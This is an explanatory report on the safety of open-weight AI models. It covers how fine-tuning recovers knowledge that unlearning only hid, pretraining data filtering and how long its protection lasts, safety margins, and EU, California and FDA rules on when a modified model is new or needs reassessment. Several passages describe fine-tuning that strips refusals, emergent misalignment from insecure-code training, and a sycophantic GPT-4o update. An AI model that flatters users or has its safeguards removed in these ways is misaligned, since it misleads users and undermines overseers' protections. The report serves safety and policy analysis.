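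On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied another input test that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that test on 60 of the 65 models.

The most successful unlearning method reduced the model's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest input test raised accuracy only to 28%, so the knowledge appeared to be gone. But the strongest test that altered the model itself raised accuracy to 66%. All the fine-tuning tests used 16 training steps or fewer, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removing it.

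One method, TAR, held accuracy to 36% under every test. But the model's score for conversation fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, which left it with little practical use.

These results support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unforeseen prompts might bring out, but they are weaker support for precise prediction. When the team used four test results to predict a model's worst response to inputs, including alteration tests raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases.

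A fine-tuning test can overestimate what prompting would elicit from a model and still underestimate what better fine-tuning would elicit. For open-weight models, the comparison with better fine-tuning matters more, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them further.

### Why a developer's attempt may fall short

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's potential. Their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, and the software around the model was simple. The weights of gpt-oss date from 2025, but anyone who tries again later can use whatever data, tools and training methods exist by then.

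OpenAI's team also used the company's own reinforcement learning software, specialist data sets and a large budget, which most outsiders lacked. The study's estimate may therefore be too high for a typical outsider in 2025 and too low for a skilled group several years later.

Developers' test reports are more useful if they show how results change with effort, as METR recommended, instead of giving a single score. Wallace and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded in cybersecurity exercises for professionals. By extending the curve, they estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts per exercise. If later tools make each attempt cheaper, a reader can use the curve to estimate roughly how the result would change. However, a curve fitted to one model can't be used to predict the effect of a new technique, and this one covers repeated attempts, not further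 training.

It is easier to predict how a later version will differ in its refusals than in its abilities. OpenAI's team reduced refusals to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. A developer assessing severe risks from an open-weight model should therefore assume that at least some users will have a copy that never refuses, and ask how much harm they could do with its abilities.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

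If fine-tuning can recover hidden knowledge, a developer might prevent the model from acquiring it. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training begins. Anyone who later modifies the model then has to teach it the subject instead of uncovering it, which should take more work.

#### Deep Ignorance

In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version, used late in training, discarded such documents only if a small classifier also flagged them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and performance on unrelated tests didn't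 noticeably fall.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled a safeguard added after pre-training. Filtering therefore has an advantage over refusals when a customer fine-tunes on harmless data, because such training can weaken refusals.

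The protection has several limits. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer correctly, so a search tool could supply some of what the filter removed. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together. The models were also small and not trained as assistants, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure dangerous ability only indirectly. The researchers also point out that others may be able to restore more of the removed knowledge than they did.

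O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, draws a similar distinction. The amount removed also matters. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction.

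#### How long the protection lasts

Three studies from 2026 measured how much further training it takes to undo filtering. They used different subjects and different definitions of success:

| Study | Material left out | Largest model | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | Knowledge still well below the unfiltered model's after about 300 million tokens |
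| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | 1.8 billion | About ten times as resistant as a model treated by unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Performance restored for under 80 dollars |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medical text | 1 billion | Performance restored with 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medical text | 1 billion | Performance restored with 2.09 million tokens |

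*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment that used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The researchers removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which kept more of the useful surrounding text. Their largest model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger.

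Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which developers usually release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Training on the missing data restored the lost performance. Even the largest model needed at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for this, which is about 0.4% of its original training compute by the usual estimate. On one task, training on non-viral data also restored part of the lost performance, so the reassuring result with Wikipedia text may not hold for every kind of model.

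Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars in computing for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the data may be the real obstacle, since the research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over 200,000 dollars to make. That obstacle is much smaller for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

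In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can do more than leave the text out. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step on medical text in the opposite direction. In simplified form, that step is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where c sets its strength. The plus sign replaces the minus of ordinary training, so the step makes the model worse at medical text. Undoing the protection then took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, compared with three times in their smallest model. Biology suffered too, though much less than medicine.

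The 2.09 million tokens are about 20 times the 0.10 million that undid filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pre-training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood some 3,000 times as many tokens as filtering alone did here. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two papers define recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve as it picks up their vocabulary and format. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models by asking them questions. Readers therefore need to know which test was used to interpret a claim that a safeguard survives a certain amount of training.

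The studies also found different effects of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more training to recover, in absolute terms and as a share of their original training. They note that in Rathi and Radford's language models, that share fell as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing filtering alone took slightly less text in larger models, and only the added suppression became harder to undo. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

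#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI applied filtering to a much larger model in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%.

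The measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the version without them. Filtering is hard in cybersecurity because Moonshot wanted to keep general coding skills, and much of what helps a programmer repair a flaw also helps an attacker find one. The scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't measure how quickly fine-tuning could close the gap.

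### Safety margins

Since neither testing nor filtering fixes an upper limit on what a model can become, a developer can leave room for later gains. It sets the release limit below the level it considers dangerous:

$$L=D-g-e .$$

D is the danger level on a test, g allows for what others may add after release, and e allows for measurement error. If a score of 70 would be dangerous, later training and tools might add 12 points, and the test is accurate to within 3, the limit is 70 − 12 − 3 = 55. A developer whose model scores 58 should not publish the weights, even though that score is 12 points below the danger level. If the developer's own fine-tuning before release has already produced part of the expected gain, g needs to cover only the rest.

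The value of g is hard to justify, but earlier models offer some evidence. A developer could measure how much the strongest later version of each older open-weight model gained over the original release. If the new model is comparable to n old ones, the chance that its gain will exceed the largest of theirs is 1/(n + 1), which is 5% with 19 earlier models and 20% with four. This method requires the same test for every model, and it will understate g if techniques for improving models are getting better.

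Engineers face a similar problem, and they design buildings to bear several times the expected load, a practice Che and colleagues cite. But engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary, while AI developers have little comparable data and don't know exactly what level is dangerous.

A margin large enough for every reported gain could rule out most useful models. For example, the thousandfold compute-equivalent gain that Goemans and colleagues cite would add 30 points on a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10. If the danger level and measurement error stayed the same, the limit would fall from 55 to 37. A developer would need to show that gains this large are unlikely for the dangerous ability before choosing a smaller margin.

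The margin should also depend on how the model is released. A company that keeps the weights private can test again after each change and withdraw the model, so its margin has to cover only what could happen before the next test. If the weights are open, the margin has to cover all the gains people may achieve for as long as the model remains worth modifying.

Some developers also compare a model's risk with that of models already available. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that other open-weight models were already about as capable as gpt-oss in biology. This argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding the model would have prevented little, but it can fail when repeated. If ten successive releases each score 3 points higher than the best model available, the best available score rises by 30 points, even though each increase was small. Wallace and colleagues recognise this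 danger and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

Outsiders can't work out how large a margin gpt-oss had. The main model it was compared with, o3, was itself close to the "High" threshold in biology and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests, according to METR. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasons for them. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks generally lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

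## When a modified model counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on the provider of each general-purpose AI model. The provider is the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act recognises that people can fine-tune one model into another, but it sets no test for when a modified model becomes a new one with a new provider. Without a test, the duties could apply to all the tens of thousands of fine-tunes that people publish each year, or to none.

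The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and bases its enforcement on these guidelines. They aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The original text of 18 July 2025 still seems to be current. The Commission's page had no later version on 1 May 2026. An amending law applied from 27 July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* concerns the test for modified models.

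The guidelines rely heavily on training compute. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The larger Olmo 3 model, at about 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two thresholds.

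### Changes by the original provider

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. On this reading, every update to GPT-4o, including the sycophantic one, produced a version of the same model, and Olmo 3.1 Think is the same model as Olmo 3 Think.

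The Commission chose this broad definition because developers build models in many connected steps, such as merging and quantisation, and it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. Under this definition, an updated model may still behave differently from the old one. A provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing that risk.

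*GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that earlier drafts also applied a compute threshold to the original provider. If that provider's later training used more than a third of the original compute, the result would have counted as a new model. The final version has no such limit for original providers.

Whether a modified model counts as new affects its compliance deadline as well as its name. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines extend this period to the model's whole lifecycle. Clifford Chance says this supports the argument that a provider can keep modifying an old model without losing the extra time. A new large pre-training run would create a new model, which would not get the extra time. A long round of continued pre-training is harder to classify, because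 it also uses a lot of data but starts from existing weights.

### Changes by anyone else

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the compute spent on the modification:

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}} .$$

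Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead:

| What the modifier knows | Compute above which it probably becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
| Not enough, and the original model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
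| Not enough, and the original is another general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators, and companies building products on it, need new information. That much training probably also uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content that the Act requires. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining by someone else will change that risk. The modified model then also counts as having systemic risk.

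The Commission made the threshold relative so that people modifying large and small models would be treated alike. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so under a single fixed threshold, someone modifying a large model would reach it with much less new data than someone modifying a small one.

It isn't always obvious who has modified a model, for example when a customer uses a hosted fine-tuning service. The Commission decides these cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later AI Office FAQ also links the duties to how much the model was modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

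### A worked example

For many language models, the guidelines allow the estimate of training compute used earlier for Olmo 3:

$$C\approx 6\,P\,D,$$

where P is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens used about

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

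A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Now suppose the law firm fine-tunes the model on 2,000 contracts and their summaries, averaging 5,000 tokens per pair, and goes through the data once. That makes 10 million tokens and takes

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(10\times10^{6})=4.2\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about 500,000 times less than the threshold. Even a hundred passes through the data would leave the firm 5,000 times below it.

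When the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, so the rule depends only on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. In this example, that means more than 5 trillion tokens, and few companies have that much text.

The threshold is much lower for a modifier who lacks information about how the original model was trained. The model in the example is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so unless the Commission has designated it as having systemic risk, the fallback is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A modifier would reach this with about 79 billion tokens, compared with 63 times as many under the main rule. A modifier close to the fallback therefore has good reason to find out how the original developer trained the model, and a developer that publishes its token count helps everyone who builds on its work.

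The one-third threshold is lower in absolute terms for smaller models. At Ai2's price of 2 dollars per processor-hour, the main pre-training run of the larger Olmo 3 model cost roughly 1.95 million dollars. A third of that is about 650,000 dollars, which most small firms can't afford but a large company easily can.

#### What counts towards the total

The 6PD estimate can miss computation that providers have to count when they work out whether a model has systemic risk. If a provider generates its own training examples and keeps them private, it must include the compute used to generate them. A provider that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute for testing the model or for failed experiments.

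A model's compute figure can also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a method called distillation. The new model can gain a lot of ability this way with relatively little training, so its own figure can be a poor guide to the work behind its abilities.

Estimates must be accurate to within 30%. An error that large could change the result in a case close to the threshold, but not for the law firm.

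### Small training runs with large effects

The compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to how much the model changed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Assuming 500 tokens per example, that is 3 million tokens, less than a third of the law firm's data. Maiwald and colleagues restored protein models' performance on viruses by retraining them with at most about 0.4% of their original training compute, about 80 times less than the Commission's threshold.

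Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from a site such as 4chan. They argue that modifiers must be able to become providers, because otherwise neither the organisation nor the original provider would have to address the new risk under the Act's systemic-risk rules. But this fine-tune would probably use far less than a third of the original compute, so it too would fall below the Commission's indicator.

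#### How far the Commission's reasons answer this

The threshold's main advantage is that it is easy to check. A company can estimate its compute with one multiplication before training starts. Any test based on behaviour would require the company to train and examine the model before finding out whether it had a provider's duties.

The threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as deliberately high, so that most people can fine-tune models without taking on these duties. A lower threshold could cover many of the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, including ones that hardly anyone uses.

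The Commission says that few current modifications reach the threshold, and that it is mainly meant for the future, when modifiers may use more compute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed during drafting that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

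These are good reasons for using compute as a first filter, but they don't make it a good measure of change. The most direct answer to the objection is that the threshold is only indicative. The underlying standard is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a small fine-tune with a large effect could still make the modifier a provider. But the Commission weakens this answer in its FAQ, where it says modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who reads only the FAQ would have no reason to look for other significant changes.

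Even under the broader standard, a model that loses its safety training may not count as new. UltraMedical gave many more unsafe answers than the Llama model it came from, but its generality and capabilities may not have changed much, because the original model may already have had the information and declined to give it. The Act reserves "systemic risk" for the most advanced models, and an 8-billion-weight Llama isn't one of them. A regulator could therefore measure the change accurately and still conclude that UltraMedical's maker had not become a new provider.

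#### Modifications that add up

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes count together. If a company retrains a model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time, no single round reaches the one-third threshold, but the total is 40%. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case the rounds are counted together. For a company that updates its models as often as Cursor, this could eventually determine whether it is a provider.

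A similar problem arises when different companies modify the same model in turn. If one company uses 20% of the original compute and publishes the result, and a second adds another 20%, the final model has had 40% more training than the original, even though neither company has crossed the threshold alone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement in individual cases may settle some of these questions.

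#### Adding a check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg accept that compute thresholds are crude, but think the alternatives are crude too. They propose combining a threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification has created or increased. This could catch the hate-speech model, but it would make the test less predictable, because two careful assessors might disagree about whether a risk had grown. If every modifier below the threshold had to do the scanning, the law firm would lose most of the benefit of a simple rule.

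### Comparing behaviour before and after

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed, either directly or through proxies that predict the change. The result could be one factor among several in deciding whether the model is new. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

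#### Ability profiles

One direct method gives each model a score in each of four broad areas of ability, based on how difficult a task it can manage. The difference between the original model and the modified one is then

$$d_1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}\right|,$$

where C₀,ᵢ and Cₐ,ᵢ are the original and altered models' levels in area i, and n is the number of areas. Suppose the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the modified model scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. The second score has fallen by 1 and the third has risen by 2, so d₁ is 3.

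Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single change, which is 2 in this example. They prefer the sum because it includes every ability and keeps track of successive modifications. If another update raises the third score by another level, the distance from the original becomes 4. If the update instead returns that score to 2, the distance falls to 1, as it should, because the model is now closer to the original. A regulator that always compared a model with the original would therefore detect when many small updates, each below the limit, together exceed it.

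The sum counts a two-level gain the same as a two-level loss, although a model that has improved may pose more risk than one that has got worse. The four areas are also broad, so a model that improved greatly at a few specialised tasks could still count as the same model.

Changes in a model's propensities, or behavioural tendencies, are an even bigger problem. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals but leaves its abilities unchanged, d₁ can be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this to future work. Without that addition, their preferred measure could miss most of the loss of safety training described earlier and much of emergent misalignment.

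#### Answers to individual questions

The other direct method compares the two models' answers question by question, so it can detect changes that don't show up in an average score, such as those in GPT-4's medical exam answers in 2023.

The proposed measure is called chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA. It is designed for multiple-choice questions and takes account of how much two models of a given accuracy would agree by chance:

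$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Here c_obs is the agreement observed between the models, and c_exp is the agreement expected if they were unrelated but had the same accuracy as before. With four options per question, and average probabilities p̄₁ and p̄₂ on the right answer,

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{3} .$$

The simplest version of CAPA uses only the option each model chooses. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two models are each right 80% of the time, they should agree on about 65% of questions by chance. CAPA is only 0.13 if they agree on 70% of questions, and 0.71 if they agree on 90%.

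The full version uses the probability a model gives to every option, so it can detect shifts that don't change the chosen answer. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. An uncertain model therefore gets a low score even when compared with itself, which makes it harder to use the score to judge whether a model has changed. Suppose a model always gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the other three options 20%, 10% and 10%. Its observed agreement with an identical copy is 0.42, the expected agreement is 0.413, and CAPA is about 0.01. A regulator that treated every score below 0.5 as a sign of a new model would misclassify the copy.

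The regulator could avoid this by first scoring the original against itself and then measuring how far the modified model falls below that baseline. Kaplan took a similar precaution in his test for changes in behaviour.

CAPA also depends on the choice of questions. Chemistry questions would show little about how training on poetry changed a model. A regulator worried about one kind of harm could therefore choose questions on that subject. But CAPA works best with access to the model's probabilities, which many APIs don't provide, and nobody had tested the suggested version for open-ended answers.

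Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to use ability profiles to decide whether a general-purpose model is new, because the law defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Comparing individual answers would require a huge set of questions, since a narrow set would represent overall behaviour poorly. Regulators could also reuse the profiles to decide whether a model is general-purpose. These practical reasons carry less weight if the concern is a narrow but dangerous change.

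#### Proxies, and the experiments still to do

Testing every modified model would be slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies based on the modification itself, such as its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. The Commission's one-third rule is one such proxy.

No proxy for how much a model has changed suits every method of modifying it. Compute applies to fine-tuning and distillation, but Pacchiardi and colleagues don't consider it applicable to quantisation. LoRA needs less compute than full fine-tuning, so using the same amount on each needn't change the model equally. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them, so a threshold based on the work needed to teach a model something new will be too high to detect the loss of something it already has, including its tendency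 to refuse harmful requests.

The study reports no experiments. It sets out a procedure for others to follow:

1. Choose one method of modification and list what can be measured about it.
2. Apply the method to several models, varying those quantities systematically.
3. Measure how far each model's ability profile moves.
4. If any of the quantities predicts the movement well, use it to set a threshold.

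To test quantisation, researchers could store GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B with 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and run each version on the same tasks. These are small, old models, so researchers would still have to show that a threshold based on them worked for current ones. The effects of fine-tuning will probably be harder to predict, since nobody has explained why UltraMedical became so much less safe than another medical version of the same model.

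#### Where to put the cut-off

Both direct methods produce a number, but someone still has to decide how large a change makes a model new. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a cut-off, because they see no objective answer and regard the decision as one of law and policy. They suggest it would help to know how many modified models would count as new at each possible cut-off, but they didn't have those data.

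A cut-off needs to be high enough to exclude random variation, since a model's answers can differ between two runs of the same test. Repeated tests of an unmodified model would give a minimum. Above that minimum, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. A low cut-off burdens people who have made harmless changes, while a high one means that some people who make important changes don't count as new providers. A cut-off based on compute involves the same choice. The Commission chose one third, a number that people can check, but it had no experiment showing that models change character at one third rather than at a tenth or a half.

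Behavioural tests therefore seem most useful for models that a regulator already has reason to examine, such as widely used fine-tunes of the most capable models. The regulator could keep using compute to filter other models. Even with both methods, it would miss dangerous models with few users unless someone reported them.

### California's fixed threshold

California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September that year. The final text would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than 100 million dollars. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the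 compute thresholds.

For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. The thresholds differ more for larger models. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a modifier would have reached the Californian threshold at 3% of the original compute, while the European threshold would still be a third. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was too small for SB 1047 to cover.

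The condition on cost would have become more important over time. At the efficiency and price that Ai2 reported for Olmo 3, a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $55 million, well above the $10 million minimum. If the price of computation halved every year, the same run would cost about $7 million after three years and would no longer qualify. A dollar threshold therefore exempts larger modifications as computation gets cheaper, unless lawmakers adjust it.

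SB 1047 also covered smaller changes more explicitly. A copy fine-tuned below the threshold remained a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer's safety duties extended to derivatives. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous.

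## When a changed system must be assessed again

A model can change enough to need another safety assessment while keeping the same name and provider. There are three main ways to decide when a new assessment is needed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a range of future changes before a product goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must judge each change as it comes. For the most capable general-purpose models, laws and company policies specify events or dates that trigger a new assessment.

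A hypothetical update makes these approaches easier to compare. Suppose a system handles a million cases a week and its developer retrains it weekly. The latest version makes errors in 4% of cases instead of 5%, so weekly errors fall from 50,000 to 40,000. But in one situation, which comes up once in 1,000 cases, the share of seriously harmful answers has risen from 2% to 30%, or from 20 a week to 300.

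A random test of 5,000 cases would include about five of the rare ones and would have a 22% chance of containing none of these harmful answers. A test of 100 rare cases would show about 30 harmful answers instead of two, but someone has to think of the situation first. OpenAI's testers had no test for sycophancy when they approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Approving changes in advance

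A manufacturer that wants to change a medical device may have to submit a new marketing application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

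The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the 2024 text stayed close to the earlier draft but covered all AI-enabled device software, not just machine learning. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact.

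Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a plan of this kind, helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists take usable pictures of the heart. It tells the user how to move the probe and judges the quality of the image. The following plan for such a device is invented, but it has the three required parts:

1. The manufacturer will retrain the image-quality model on scans from more hospitals and more types of ultrasound machine. It won't let the software diagnose disease.
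2. Engineers will keep the new training scans separate from the test scans. Heart specialists will grade the test scans without seeing the software's verdict. The engineers will release a new version only if it stays within fixed limits, and will restore the old one if complaints rise.
3. The expected benefit is fewer repeat scans. The main risk is that the software accepts a poor image and a doctor misses a disease, so the engineers will report results separately for patients whose hearts are hard to image.

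The limits in the second part could take this form:

$$A_{\text{new}}\ge A_{0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{g,\text{new}}\le H_{g,0}+\varepsilon_g\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } G .$$

A is overall accuracy, and H with subscript g is the rate of serious errors in situation g. The subscript 0 marks the version the FDA authorised, ε is the increase the plan allows, and G is the list of situations the manufacturer tests separately.

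The weekly update easily meets the condition on accuracy. Suppose its rare situation is a patient with an unusual chest deformity. If that deformity is in G, the update fails because 30% is far above 2%, and the old version stays in use. If nobody listed the deformity in G, the manufacturer can release the update under the existing authorisation without the FDA reviewing it first.

Engineers also have to compare each new version with the authorised one. Suppose the plan tolerates an increase of 0.5 percentage points in serious errors, and each weekly update adds 0.4. If engineers compare each version only with the previous week's, every update passes, and after a year the rate has risen by 20.8 points. The second update would fail a comparison with the authorised version, because the total increase would then be 0.8 points.

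Most of the work in a plan comes at the start, and much of it goes into covering rare situations. To collect 100 scans of patients with a one-in-1,000 condition, a manufacturer may have to search the records of about 100,000 people. It also needs fresh test scans from time to time, because engineers who use the same test 52 times a year and keep whatever passes will gradually select versions that suit the test. In return, the manufacturer can improve the device without waiting for a new decision, which matters because AI devices may need repeated adjustment, as National Law Review points out.

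### Judging each change under the AI Act

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and some safety components of products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. The rules on changing these systems are separate from the one-third compute rule for general-purpose models.

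*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, however, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

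The Act explicitly exempts some changes to systems that keep learning after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and recorded it in the technical documentation. The system must stay within the limits of that first assessment. The FDA's approach is similar, but the FDA reviews a device maker's plan, while the provider of a hiring system generally carries out the conformity assessment itself.

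None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending law of July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Pinsent Masons, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

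#### Changes that are hard to classify

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to decide on promotions, gives it staff attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. It then gives four smaller changes whose status is less clear:

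- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, with no new data or features.
- It periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

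Moving a cut-off involves no training, so a measure based on training compute would miss the change, even though it can affect more applicants than a round of retraining does.

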